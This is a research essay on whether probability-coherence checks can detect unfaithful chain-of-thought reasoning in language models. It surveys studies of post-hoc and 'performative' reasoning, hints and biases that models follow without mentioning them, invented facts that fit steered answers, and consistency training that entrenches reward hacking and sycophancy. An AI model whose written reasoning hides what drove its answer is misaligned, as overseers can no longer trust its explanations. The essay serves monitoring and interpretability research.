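The same model could look much less inconsistent if it stated probabilities instead. Suppose it knows almost nothing about two films and gives a probability of 0.55 that the first came out later and 0.55 that the second did. These probabilities miss the rule by only 0.10. But if the model must answer Yes or No and always picks the likelier answer, it will answer Yes to both questions, and the shares of Yes will miss the rule by 1. Yes-or-No answers can therefore make a slight lean toward Yes look like a flat contradiction when the model knows little and can't say so.

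Yes and No answers can also hide incoherence. A model that gives a probability of 0.9 to one statement and 0.4 to its opposite would answer Yes to the first and No to the second. Those answers are consistent, but the probabilities sum to 1.3 instead of 1.

To apply the design to probabilities, a tester would ask each question in the pair many times in separate sessions, have the model reason each time, and average the stated probabilities. The sum of the two averages minus 1 gives a signed residual, which the tester can compare with the model's noise floor instead of a fixed threshold of 0.5. The tester would then use unrelated questions to check for a general lean toward high or low probabilities, and check whether the facts and standards in the model's arguments change between the two sets of transcripts.

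### Pairs that are not quite opposites

The argument fails if both answers can be true. Mérida in Venezuela has an area of about 27 square kilometres according to one version of Wikipedia and 59 according to another. A model that uses a different figure for each question can contradict itself without getting either figure wrong.

Arcuschin and colleagues removed ambiguous questions in five rounds, which lowered the range of rates across models from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. One of the researchers then judged a sample of the surviving pairs without seeing the filter's labels and still found 2.0% ambiguous. That much ambiguity can't account for most of GPT-4o-mini's 13.5%, but it could in principle account for all of DeepSeek R1's 0.37%, so we shouldn't conclude much from the rates of the best models.

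Models also had to answer Yes or No even when they were uncertain. When they could answer "N/A" instead, the rate fell from 7.4% to 4.8% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 0.49% to 0.06% for ChatGPT-4o. It hardly changed for GPT-4o-mini and rose slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that can state a probability can similarly express uncertainty by answering 0.5, though it may not do so.

### Two sessions and one judgment

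Even when the questions are exact opposites, the two answers may not come from a single judgment. The model may have no stored opinion about interest rates and may form one only after reading each question.

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) makes this point about simulations in which language models play people who influence each other's opinions. Each simulated person sees a claim, their own previous probability for it and their neighbours' probabilities, then states a new probability. Imel and Qi rewrote each claim as its opposite and replaced every probability p in the prompt with 1 − p, so the original and rewritten prompts carried the same information. The answers to the two prompts should then have summed to 1. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, their sum averaged 1.18 across 2,304 situations from a running simulation.

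In a more controlled test, Imel and Qi described two possible outcomes without using the word "not", for example that a token was red or that it was blue. All three small models they tested gave incoherent answers. The incoherence was two to ten times as large as the change in the models' answers when the researchers reworded a statement without changing its meaning, and it persisted when they averaged 80 repeated answers. As in Zhu and Griffiths's tests, the models wrote no reasoning, so none could have been unfaithful.

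Imel and Qi observe that separate requests have separate contexts, so the rules of probability alone don't require the two answers to agree. The rules apply to one person's beliefs at one time. Two sessions with the same model are more like two people with the same education, who may disagree even though each is coherent. We can still criticise the model for letting the wording affect its answer, but this criticism doesn't require that the model had a hidden judgment which one of the answers misreported.

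### Honest errors and nudged reasoning

Even if the model has one settled view of the economy, each paragraph of reasoning may have determined the probability stated after it. The reasoning in one session might start from misremembered inflation figures and follow correctly from them, while the reasoning in the other might focus mainly on the speeches. Smolin and Wilder found that probabilities for the same case can vary a good deal with the reasoning that precedes them.

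This case is therefore compatible with the premise that the same reasoning carries over. The inflation paragraph would have led to 0.3 for no cut if the model had written it again in the second session, but the model wrote something else. To reach the conclusion, we also have to assume that a model guided by its reasoning would reason the same way both times.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) identifies a general version of this assumption behind many tests of faithfulness, namely that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Applied to the bank, this implies that different reasoning led to the two conflicting answers. The written paragraphs also differed, as they should if they were faithful. The assumption counts against the written reasoning only when it stays the same while the answers conflict,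 as in the pairs where Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to reverse its answer.

Asking the same question repeatedly rules out chance differences between sessions, but the wording may push the reasoning in the same direction every time. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this effect using multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as a professor's opinion, in favour of a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions, they picked a chain of thought in which a model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied its first few sentences into a new prompt without the hint, had the model finish the reasoning 100 times, and repeated this with more and more of the original text.

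The more text they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Since the new prompt had no hint, the hint's influence must have come through the copied sentences. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". At each step, the hint slightly changes which fact the model recalls or whether it goes back to check its work (the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often with a hint). An earlier post on these experiments, *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, gives the example of a supporting argument whose chance of appearing rises from 5% to 10%. The post also reports informal tests in which stronger models often found nothing wrong with the nudged reasoning, even when they could answer the question correctly.

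Nudged reasoning can produce the same contradictions as post-hoc reasoning. The words "without a cut" might make the model slightly more likely to think of reasons for caution, and after ten sentences those reasons might raise its probability to 0.5. The reasoning would be incomplete because it doesn't mention the effect of the wording, but it would still have produced the number. The experiments used one 14-billion-parameter model and hand-picked chains of thought, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

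### Outputs and inner workings

Parcalabescu and Frank object that faithfulness tests measure only self-consistency, and their objection applies here too. As evidence, they ran several published faithfulness tests on the same 11 models and five tasks. The results differed widely, which would be odd if the tests all measured one property of a model's reasoning.

Arcuschin and colleagues accept much of this. They say they measure "behavioural faithfulness", which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the model's internal computations. Even if it is necessary, a failed test does not prove that either chain of thought misdescribes how the model reached its answer. The test compares the model's answers to a pair of questions, so failure shows only that no single stable rule explains its behaviour on both.

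Jacovi and Goldberg foresaw another difficulty with treating a failed test as proof. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined tester will always find a case where the explanation doesn't match the process. They recommend measuring how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. On this view, GPT-4o-mini's higher rate of contradictions is more informative than any single contradiction.

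### A lean that the reasoning omits

Systematic contradictions are better evidence of post-hoc reasoning than isolated ones. If a model contradicted itself only because of independent mistakes, it should answer Yes to both questions about as often as it answers No to both. A strong imbalance suggests a common cause unrelated to the particular books or rivers.

The conditions that Arcuschin and colleagues used to identify a lean toward one answer are a fairly weak test, because the contradictory pairs help to create the lean. If the model always answers Yes to both questions in ten of 100 pairs, those ten alone would raise the share of Yes answers from 50% to 55%, enough for all ten to count as unfaithful. A tester could avoid this by measuring the lean on half of the pairs and looking for contradictions in the other half.

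A model's internal activations also provide some evidence. Arcuschin and colleagues trained a simple formula to predict Llama 3.3 70B's share of Yes answers for each kind of question from its activations before it began to reason. At its best, the formula explained about two thirds of the variation for kinds of question it had not seen in training. The model's lean was therefore partly present before the reasoning started. The researchers didn't change those activations to see whether the answers would change too, so they haven't shown that this early signal causes the lean.

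A lean matters more for faithfulness if the model never mentions it in its reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tests for such leans by changing one detail in an application, such as the applicant's religion, and counting how often the decision changes in each direction. It reports a hidden bias if one direction is significantly more common and the model cites the detail as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changes. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed. In one case, it called an applicant's debts an insurmountable concern, but when the applicant's religion was changed, it decided that good credit outweighed the same debts.

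Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such omissions may only mean that the reasoning is incomplete. They gave small models hints and found that at least 80% of the chains of thought that followed a hint did not mention it. But when Gemma 3 4B followed a professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90%. For hints hidden in the formatting of the prompt, extra attempts made little difference. Like Macar and colleagues, they also found that unmentioned hints influenced answers partly through the written reasoning. Mentioning a hint once in 16 attempts doesn't make the other 15 explanations complete, but it suggests that the model has no fixed tendency to conceal the hint. Parcalabescu and Frank add that we can't expect a model to mention an influence it doesn't recognise.

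Arguments that change to suit the answer are more suspicious than simple omissions, which would leave the rest of the reasoning unchanged. Experiments by Cox and colleagues show that a settled answer can cause such changes. They pushed Gemma 2 9B's internal activity toward the wrong answer on questions about sport and examined 69 of its responses. In 31, the model invented facts that supported the wrong answer. In 34, it stated true facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them. They think it unlikely that the push made the model reason sincerely from false beliefs, because the model had to assign a player and a move to the same sport, and it picked different sports in different responses.

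A lean in unrelated questions can therefore support two different conclusions about the model's answers on the bank. If the model adds 0.1 to every uncertain probability but argues the same way under both wordings, the lean probably affects only the final number. If the model calls inflation the most important factor when asked about a cut, and nearly irrelevant when asked about no cut, the lean has also affected the argument. We don't yet know in either case whether the argument affected the number.

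### Moving the argument to the other question

To find out whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning, a tester has to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In a related setting, *Breaking the Chain* (2026) counts a model as strongly faithful only if its answer fits its intermediate steps both before and after such a change.

Removing a model's reasoning can have little effect on its answers even when misleading reasoning would change many of them. When Cox and colleagues replaced correct chains of thought with three dots, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models evidently didn't need the reasoning they had written. But on questions about whether a statement contained an anachronism, a misleading chain of thought changed more than half of the answers for every model. A model can thus have an answer before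 it reasons and still change it if the reasoning supports a different one.

A pair of contradictory forecasts is convenient for this kind of test because it includes two arguments that led to different numbers. A tester could take the paragraph about inflation from the first session, delete the 0.7, and place it under the question about no cut. If the paragraph determines the answer, the model should now give about 0.3. If the model chose its original answer to that question independently of the argument, it should stay near 0.5. An answer of 0.4 would suggest that the argument accounts for about half of the conflict. The tester should also put each paragraph back under its own question to check that the model gives the original numbers again.

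A change to 0.3 would show that the text matters, but not that the model used it for the reasons it gives. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, found that the influence of a chain of thought and its faithfulness don't always coincide. An answer that stays at 0.5 is also inconclusive, because models may ignore text they would not have written themselves. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into models' reasoning about whether to blackmail someone, sentences written by hand or taken from elsewhere had little effect on the decision. Sentences the model had generated at that point had much larger effects.

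The tester can get around this by asking the question about no cut a few hundred times and sorting the arguments the model writes on its own. Some will focus on inflation and others on the governors' speeches. If the average probability is 0.5 for both groups, the choice between those arguments probably didn't affect the probability the model gave.

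## Coherent answers with unfaithful reasoning

An argument that has no effect on a model's answer can't make that answer incoherent. Suppose a model settles on a probability of 0.6 for an interest rate cut as soon as it reads any question about the central bank. When we ask about a cut, it writes about inflation and answers 0.6. When we ask about no cut, it writes about the governors' speeches and answers 0.4. It gives 0.4 to a stock market rally given a cut, and 0.24 to getting both. These numbers pass every check because they all come from one probability distribution, and the paragraphs that precede them could be about anything. (For the same reason, a fixed belief gets a perfect Martingale Score of zero.)

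A model that really worked out each answer might do worse on coherence checks, because its reasoning would differ from session to session and its probabilities would vary with the reasoning, as they did in Smolin and Wilder's tests. Passing a check could then be evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful. For illustration, if 80% of unfaithful cases and 60% of faithful ones passed, a pass would raise the probability of unfaithful reasoning from a third to 40%. How realistic this is depends partly on how often models settle on an answer before they write anything.

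### Answers without the reasoning

The simplest way to test whether a chain of thought changes a model's answer is forced answering, which means interrupting the reasoning and asking for the answer at that point. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used an early version of this test, interrupting after each sentence. The full chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

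The researchers also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning. One problem said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain of thought, the model calculated 6% and picked a wrong option, so it was evidently using its written steps on that problem. But how much the model relied on its reasoning did not closely match how much the reasoning helped. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the model relied on it more than it did on any other task except algebra.

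*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) applied forced answering to forecasts. The researchers used Eternis-Forecaster, a model trained specifically to forecast, on open-ended questions such as where a court hearing would take place. The model gives a short answer and a probability that it is right. To force an immediate answer from the 32-billion-parameter version, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section after the question. They ran each question ten times this way and ten times with normal reasoning.

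| Question set | Rank correlation between confidence with and without reasoning | Forced answer matched the usual one |
|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 0.90 | 67% |
| Al Jazeera news, late 2025 | 0.87 | 64% |
| Al Jazeera news, early 2026 | 0.78 | 56% |

The stated probabilities were not systematically higher or lower with reasoning than without. On the main test set, reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and led back to the same wrong answer in 72%. The main effect of reasoning, seen on about two thirds of the questions, was to make the model more certain of the answer it already rated most likely.

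These results suggest that the forecasts were largely fixed in advance, but they don't prove that the reasoning had no effect. Someone may guess that 7 × 8 is 56 and then work it out. The calculation confirms the guess, but it could have changed the answer if the guess had been wrong.

A fixed forecast can also be incoherent. Qwen3.8-27B was incoherent even with reasoning switched off, so the judgment a model forms on reading a question can depend on the wording. Sarfati and colleagues' main experiments did not include linked questions, so they don't show whether a forecaster with largely fixed answers would pass a coherence check.

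### Reading the answer early

Researchers can also look for a settled answer inside the model. They usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts something from the model's internal activations. Cox and colleagues used probes to predict five small models' eventual yes-or-no answers from activations taken just before the models began to reason. They scored the probes by how often they ranked a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5.

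Every probe scored at least 0.98 on questions about anachronisms, while scores on logical deduction ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. The probes scored lower on the task where the models needed more reasoning. For Gemma 2 9B, writing out its reasoning raised accuracy on logical deduction from 65.4% to 89.6%, but on anachronisms only from 87.4% to 87.8%. Pushing the activations in the probe's direction also changed more answers than equally large pushes in random directions, so the early signal influences the answer as well as predicting it.

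Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar split in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At each point in a chain of thought, they predicted the final answer using a probe, forced answering, and a separate language model that read the text so far and named an answer only if the text had indicated one. On MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering could often identify the final answer from the start, long before the model reading the text could. The model being tested keeps writing as though it were still deciding, which the paper calls *performative reasoning*.

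To measure this gap, they compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose as the text grew. A difference near zero means each new step improved both by about the same amount. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. Hard problems therefore seem to produce more real reasoning, although about half the gap remained for GPT-OSS-120B. Larger models' answers were also readable earlier than smaller models' on the same MMLU questions.

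A summary of this work, Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, explains that calling the reasoning "performative" doesn't mean the models are being deceptive. Training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, whether or not the text keeps an observer informed. Some of the apparent hesitation was real. Phrases such as "Wait" appeared twice as often in responses where the probe's prediction was uncertain, though individual phrases didn't reliably coincide with a change in that prediction.

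The metric measures when the text reveals an answer, not whether the argument produced it. A model that opened with "The answer is B" and then defended B for a page would score near zero, because a reader would learn the answer as early as the probe could detect it. Its argument would still be just as post-hoc as one that only appeared to weigh the options.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine models on seven sets of problems. After each reasoning step, they estimated from the activations whether the model gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. The two matched on 61.9% of steps. Most of the mismatches (58%) came at steps where the internal signal had stopped changing but the text continued. The match tended to be worse in settings where reasoning improved accuracy most,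 which is hard to reconcile with Boppana and colleagues' finding that the match was closest on hard questions.

Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring, which also counts a step as a match when the correct answer is in neither the activations nor the text. A model that never finds the answer can therefore score perfectly on a hard question. But the two studies agree that models often keep writing after the answer has settled. This later text seems to have little effect, since replacing it in a follow-up test changed final accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

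### Fixed answers and honest explanations

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three types of model on questions where earlier work had mostly found that written reasoning helps little. Reasoning changed the initial answer in 25% of cases for ordinary chat models, 24% for models trained to reason at length, and 65% for smaller models trained to imitate the output of a stronger reasoning model. The confidence of these smaller models often rose sharply near the end of the chain of thought, which suggests that their answers depended on most of it.

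An answer that doesn't change as the model reasons doesn't prove that the explanation is unfaithful. In one test, researchers added a hint to difficult science questions, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote that it was following the hint. Its confidence in the hinted answer was high from the start and stayed fairly steady, so the explanation named the real cause even though writing it didn't change the answer. Lanham and colleagues likewise warn that reasoning can be post-hoc and still faithful.

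A model's strong initial belief may also shape its later reasoning. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how confident Mistral-7B was when it answered commonsense questions directly. When the model was more confident, its later reasoning was shorter, concentrated more on one answer, and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the others. The reasoning was also more likely to support the original answer. These are correlations, and easy questions might produce the same pattern because obviously wrong options take little argument to reject. But they show how a model that has already settled on an answer could give a one-sided argument for it without any contradiction that a coherence check would detect.

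### Evidence missing from the argument

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning reflects the evidence behind a forecast. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Eternis-Forecaster, whose prompts usually contained several news articles. They removed one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons with the full prompt, and averaged the stated probability over three answers to each prompt. To measure changes in the reasoning, they compared its wording with and without the article, then subtracted the variation between repeated answers to the full prompt.

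Removing an article moved the average probability by more than 0.05 in 460 of 1,303 comparisons. In 107 of these 460 (23%), the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. Across all comparisons, the rank correlation between the change in probability and the change in wording was only 0.22.

A coherence check could easily miss an influence of this kind. Suppose an article about the governors raises the model's belief in a cut from 0.5 to 0.6, and the model never mentions it. If the article affects the underlying belief, it also lowers the answer for no cut from 0.5 to 0.4. The two answers sum to 1 with or without the article.

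The researchers then inserted a misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet 4, into 489 prompts. This time the reasoning was much more open:

- On 81.2% of the questions, the model followed the false article and cited it.
- On 14.7%, it mentioned the article but resisted it.
- On 2.5% (12 questions), it followed the article without mentioning it.

They counted a question as citing the article if any of its three answers did. Of the individual answers that followed the false article, 3.8% did not mention it.

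The 23% and the 2.5% aren't directly comparable. In the second experiment, the researchers looked for any mention of an article the model had been given, while in the first they measured how much the wording of the reasoning changed after an article was removed. Reasoning can drop one important sentence and still keep much the same wording.

Some of the 460 changes in probability may also be due to chance. If repeated answers to the same prompt varied with a standard deviation of 0.066, averages of three answers would differ by more than 0.05 in about 35% of comparisons even if the article had no effect, which is the same share as 460 out of 1,303. When a change was due to chance, reasoning that stayed the same did not omit any effect of the article.

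The researchers trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether its answer would be correct. The probe's predictions followed the stated probabilities more closely than the text did. Across both experiments, changes in the probe's prediction had a rank correlation of 0.57 with changes in the stated probability, and the two moved in the same direction 83.6% of the time. In the 107 cases where the wording hadn't changed, they still moved in the same direction 78.5% of the time.

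The researchers go too far in describing the probe as a lie detector. It shows that something in the model changed along with the forecast, but not that the model misreported anything. The comparison of 0.57 with 0.22 also favours the probe, because only the first figure includes the 489 false articles. The probe reads activations from the model's reasoning, so it may follow chance differences between runs as well as the effect of the evidence.

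### When a task requires reasoning

The evaluation organisation METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that these failures matter less than they seem to. METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad, not a report. A model doesn't need to write down a step it can compute internally, but if it can't do the task without the scratchpad, the important steps have to appear there.

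To test this, METR gave models maths problems that the models had failed in ten out of ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others hid it in a calculation or a puzzle. If a model then solved the problem, it had presumably used the clue. For clues too complex to use without written reasoning, METR examined 21,272 runs of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, and found only three that were plausibly unfaithful.

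That result depends on a relaxed standard. METR counted reasoning as faithful if it either showed every major step in working out the clue or acknowledged using the clue. In METR's hypothetical example, a model claims to have learned in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then carries out the rest of the clue's calculation. This counts as faithful even though the story about the dream is false. The models weren't reliably faithful under a stricter standard that required them to mention the clue, even when the clues were complex.

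METR also had OpenAI's o3 model read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judge whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It still caught 99% when the models could understand the clue at once. An incomplete explanation can therefore still reveal that a model used a clue. Detection was probably easier because solving a hard maths problem looks very different from being given the answer.

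METR's argument is least reassuring about forecasts like those of Eternis-Forecaster. When a model can state nearly the same confidence immediately, the important steps don't have to appear in its text. The argument applies better to the protein problem described earlier, where Gemma got the right probabilities only after writing out the calculation.

### Numbers that agree for other reasons

A model doesn't need a stable belief to give coherent answers. If we ask for the probability of a cut and then of no cut in the same chat, it can answer 0.6 to the first and subtract that from 1 to get 0.4 for the second. It may still write a paragraph about the governors' speeches and present 0.4 as the conclusion. That paragraph would be unfaithful, but the answers would pass the coherence check because the model calculated the second from the first. This may partly explain why Andrews and Sarkar's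 model was so coherent when it saw all the questions at once.

An experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows how strongly earlier answers can affect later ones. The researchers asked models that process both images and text the same question several times, leaving all the previous reasoning and answers in the conversation. After one round, the token probabilities of the models' answers rose to near certainty, even though the models had received no new evidence.

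A model's answers can look more consistent even as the goal behind them becomes less stable. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could keep an unstated goal fixed over a conversation, using tasks that included a number-guessing game. Reasoning reduced the visible contradictions with DeepSeek-V3.1, but the paper suggests that it can also make the hidden goal drift more, because the model overcomplicates a simple task.

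Someone can also make the numbers coherent after the model has finished. A program could take the original answers of 0.7 for a cut and 0.5 for no cut, find the nearest coherent pair, and publish 0.6 and 0.4. The argument about inflation may have led to 0.7, but it now appears above the program's 0.6. A reader could still notice the mismatch if the argument contains enough figures to imply 0.7, unless another model has rewritten it to support 0.6.

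### Training for consistency

Developers could train a model to give coherent probabilities. The simplest approach would be to ask for the probability p of an event and the probability q of its negation in separate sessions, and reward the model with −(p + q − 1)². This reward is highest when p and q sum to 1, and the formula doesn't include the model's written arguments. A model could get the highest reward by reasoning more carefully, by ignoring its reasoning and relying on a fixed first impression, or by answering 0.5 every time.

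In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained for a more relevant kind of consistency, between how a model describes its behaviour and how it behaves. In one experiment, they taught a model to imitate 100 named coins with different biases, then asked it for each coin's probability of heads. The model could imitate many coins whose bias it couldn't state. The researchers then rewarded it for stating a probability that predicted its own sequences of flips.

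They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64 on ten coins left out of this training. Training on the true biases of the other 90 coins gave about the same result. The model had learned to output a probability that it was already using.

Their second experiment concerned rules for refusing harmful requests, and they trained either the model's descriptions of those rules or its behaviour. Another model used the descriptions to write requests that the first model should refuse, and training the descriptions raised the share it actually refused from 36% to 92%. Training the behaviour to follow the descriptions instead reduced the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%. The first method made the descriptions more accurate, while the second changed the model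 to fit them. That change may be just as useful for safety, but it doesn't mean that the descriptions were accurate before.

Without safeguards, the trained models tended to describe their policy in every situation as "be safe", which is hard to contradict and predicts almost nothing. A model could also match its description perfectly by stating that it would refuse everything and then doing so. Pres and colleagues therefore had to require specific rules and penalise needless refusals. A similar method for forecasts might reward a model for correctly predicting how its own probability would change after a weak jobs report. That would test the stated reason more directly than rewarding probabilities that sum to 1, though the model could still predict its reaction without being able to identify what causes it.

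Consistency training can also reinforce unwanted behavior. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models to misbehave, then applied seven methods for making a model's outputs agree with each other. The methods usually reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded, and two of them did so in 80% of runs. But every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, with reductions in only 12% to 42% of runs.

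Africa and Mani expect training for consistency to remove behaviour that varies with the prompt and strengthen behaviour that is already stable. A model that always agrees with its user has little inconsistency to remove. But consistency may account for only part of the improvements, because training models on their own outputs, without selecting the consistent ones, produced much of the reduction in the less stable problems.

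A model trained on consistent examples can learn to use its reasoning. Wang and colleagues note that their small arithmetic models could have skipped the middle step and still fit the error-free training examples perfectly. The models learned to use that step anyway, probably because it made the calculation simpler. They began to skip it only when the researchers put errors in the middle steps of more than a certain share of the training examples.

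### Other features that obey the rules

Some researchers have used coherence to search for what a model knows, on the assumption that few other things inside it would obey the rules of probability. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a probe for this purpose. It reads the model's activations for a question followed by "Yes" and the same question followed by "No", and assigns them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

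[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalizes violations of the complement rule, and the second discourages the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Training the probe doesn't require labels for which answers are correct.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that features other than knowledge can also meet these requirements. Any feature that divides questions into two groups can do so, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. The probe can give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for the first group, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for the second. Both terms are then zero for every question, so the probe gets a perfect score even though its outputs don't depend on which answers are correct.

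The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the researchers also tested whether training would find them. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and trained probes that should have learned whether each review was positive. Accuracy on that question fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", with 100% accuracy. The method had worked well on the original reviews, but coherence may have contributed little even there, since Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis in which a method without the complement rule did 97% to 98% as well.

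In a more realistic experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added a sentence giving a character called Alice's opinion of the film, and the probes learned to predict that opinion. They expect more sophisticated methods to have the same problem, because a model that can simulate other people represents their opinions as well as its own knowledge, and those opinions may be just as consistent.

The same problem applies to stated probabilities. Suppose a model bases all its forecasts about the central bank on what one well-known economist would say. If the economist's forecasts are coherent, the model will give probabilities that add up to 1, such as 0.6 for a cut and 0.4 for no cut, however we word the questions. Its stated reasoning may discuss inflation and the governors' speeches without ever mentioning the economist.

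## Error rates and the design of a useful test

A model that copies an economist could pass every coherence check, while a model that honestly reports muddled reasoning might fail several. As with a medical test, what a tester can conclude from a failed check, or *flag*, depends on how often each of these errors happens. The *sensitivity* of a check is the share of unfaithful cases that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of faithful cases that pass. The *likelihood ratio* of a flag is the sensitivity divided by 1 minus the specificity, and a flag multiplies the odds of unfaithful reasoning by this ratio.

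As a hypothetical example, suppose 10% of a model's answers have unfaithful reasoning, and a check flags 50% of those and 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 answers, we would expect:

| | Unfaithful | Faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 180 | 230 |
| Passed | 50 | 720 | 770 |

The likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. A flag raises the probability of unfaithful reasoning from 10% to 50/230, or about 22%, so nearly four in five flags are false. A pass lowers the probability to 50/770, or about 6.5%.

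If the check flagged only 5% of the faithful cases, there would be 45 false flags instead of 180, and the probability that a flagged case was unfaithful would be 50/95, or about 53%. Catching all 100 unfaithful cases while still flagging 20% of the faithful ones would help less, giving a probability of 100/280, or about 36%. When unfaithful reasoning is uncommon, reducing false flags should therefore be the first priority.

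### Whether anyone has measured these rates

As of December 2026, no published study seems to compare a coherence residual with a causal measure of faithfulness on the same answers. Potash compared residuals with errors rather than faithfulness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) describes methods that cut short, corrupt or paraphrase a chain of thought and measure how the answer or its probabilities change. Researchers could get a first estimate of the two rates by applying one of these methods to answers that have also been through a coherence check.

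The nearest labelled resource is FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of chains of thought from Shen and colleagues. Its 378 questions cover logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. Two experts labelled each chain separately, discussed their disagreements, and discarded the cases they couldn't settle. Their final agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though discussing and discarding cases would raise any such figure.

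Shen and colleagues then compared eleven detection methods with these labels. Two were baselines, one of which guessed at random. Five edited the reasoning or the question to see whether the answer changed, two used token probabilities, and two asked another language model to judge the text. The researchers scored them by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unfaithful cases caught. Averaged over the 16 combinations of model and question set, the scores out of 100 were:

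- 62 for a judge that read the whole argument
- 55 for a judge that checked each step
- 45 for planting mistakes in the reasoning
- 36 for removing steps
- 32 for random guessing

These scores are modest. About a third of the chains are unfaithful, so a method that flagged every chain would score about 50 on the whole collection.

None of the eleven methods compares probabilities across linked questions, but such a comparison would be easy to add. For each multiple-choice question, a tester could ask the same model in separate sessions how likely each option is to be correct, add up the probabilities, and compare any excess over 1 with the experts' label. The tester would have to drop questions whose options overlap, such as one that asks for an ethnic group that loves dancing and offers both "The Irish" and a sentence saying that the Irish love dancing.

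### Human labels and wrong answers

The question about dancing also shows why the labels are weak. The model picked the sentence about the Irish, and the annotator marked its reasoning unfaithful with the comment "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". The model's text is one-sided, but it doesn't show when the model settled on the answer. If a hidden influence had produced a tidy, balanced argument, the experts would probably have called it faithful, and a coherence check that caught the influence would have been marked down for a false flag.

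Experts can't easily fix this by reading more carefully. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* collects nine tasks in which the text leaves out or misrepresents what drove the model's behaviour. Human reviewers and leading language models with optimised prompts often did no better than chance on them. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed internal concepts that a model used both in its reasoning and in its direct answer, and measured how far the answer's probability fell. They similarly concluded that surface resemblance can't replace such causal tests.

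A coherence check could also look useful on this benchmark merely by detecting errors, because incoherent answers and unfaithful chains are both wrong more often. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) examined 1,303 labelled chains in the released data and found that 233 of the 340 unfaithful ones (69%) ended in a wrong answer, compared with 281 of the 963 faithful ones (29%). A wrong answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 for unfaithfulness, nearly as high as that of the hypothetical coherence check above.

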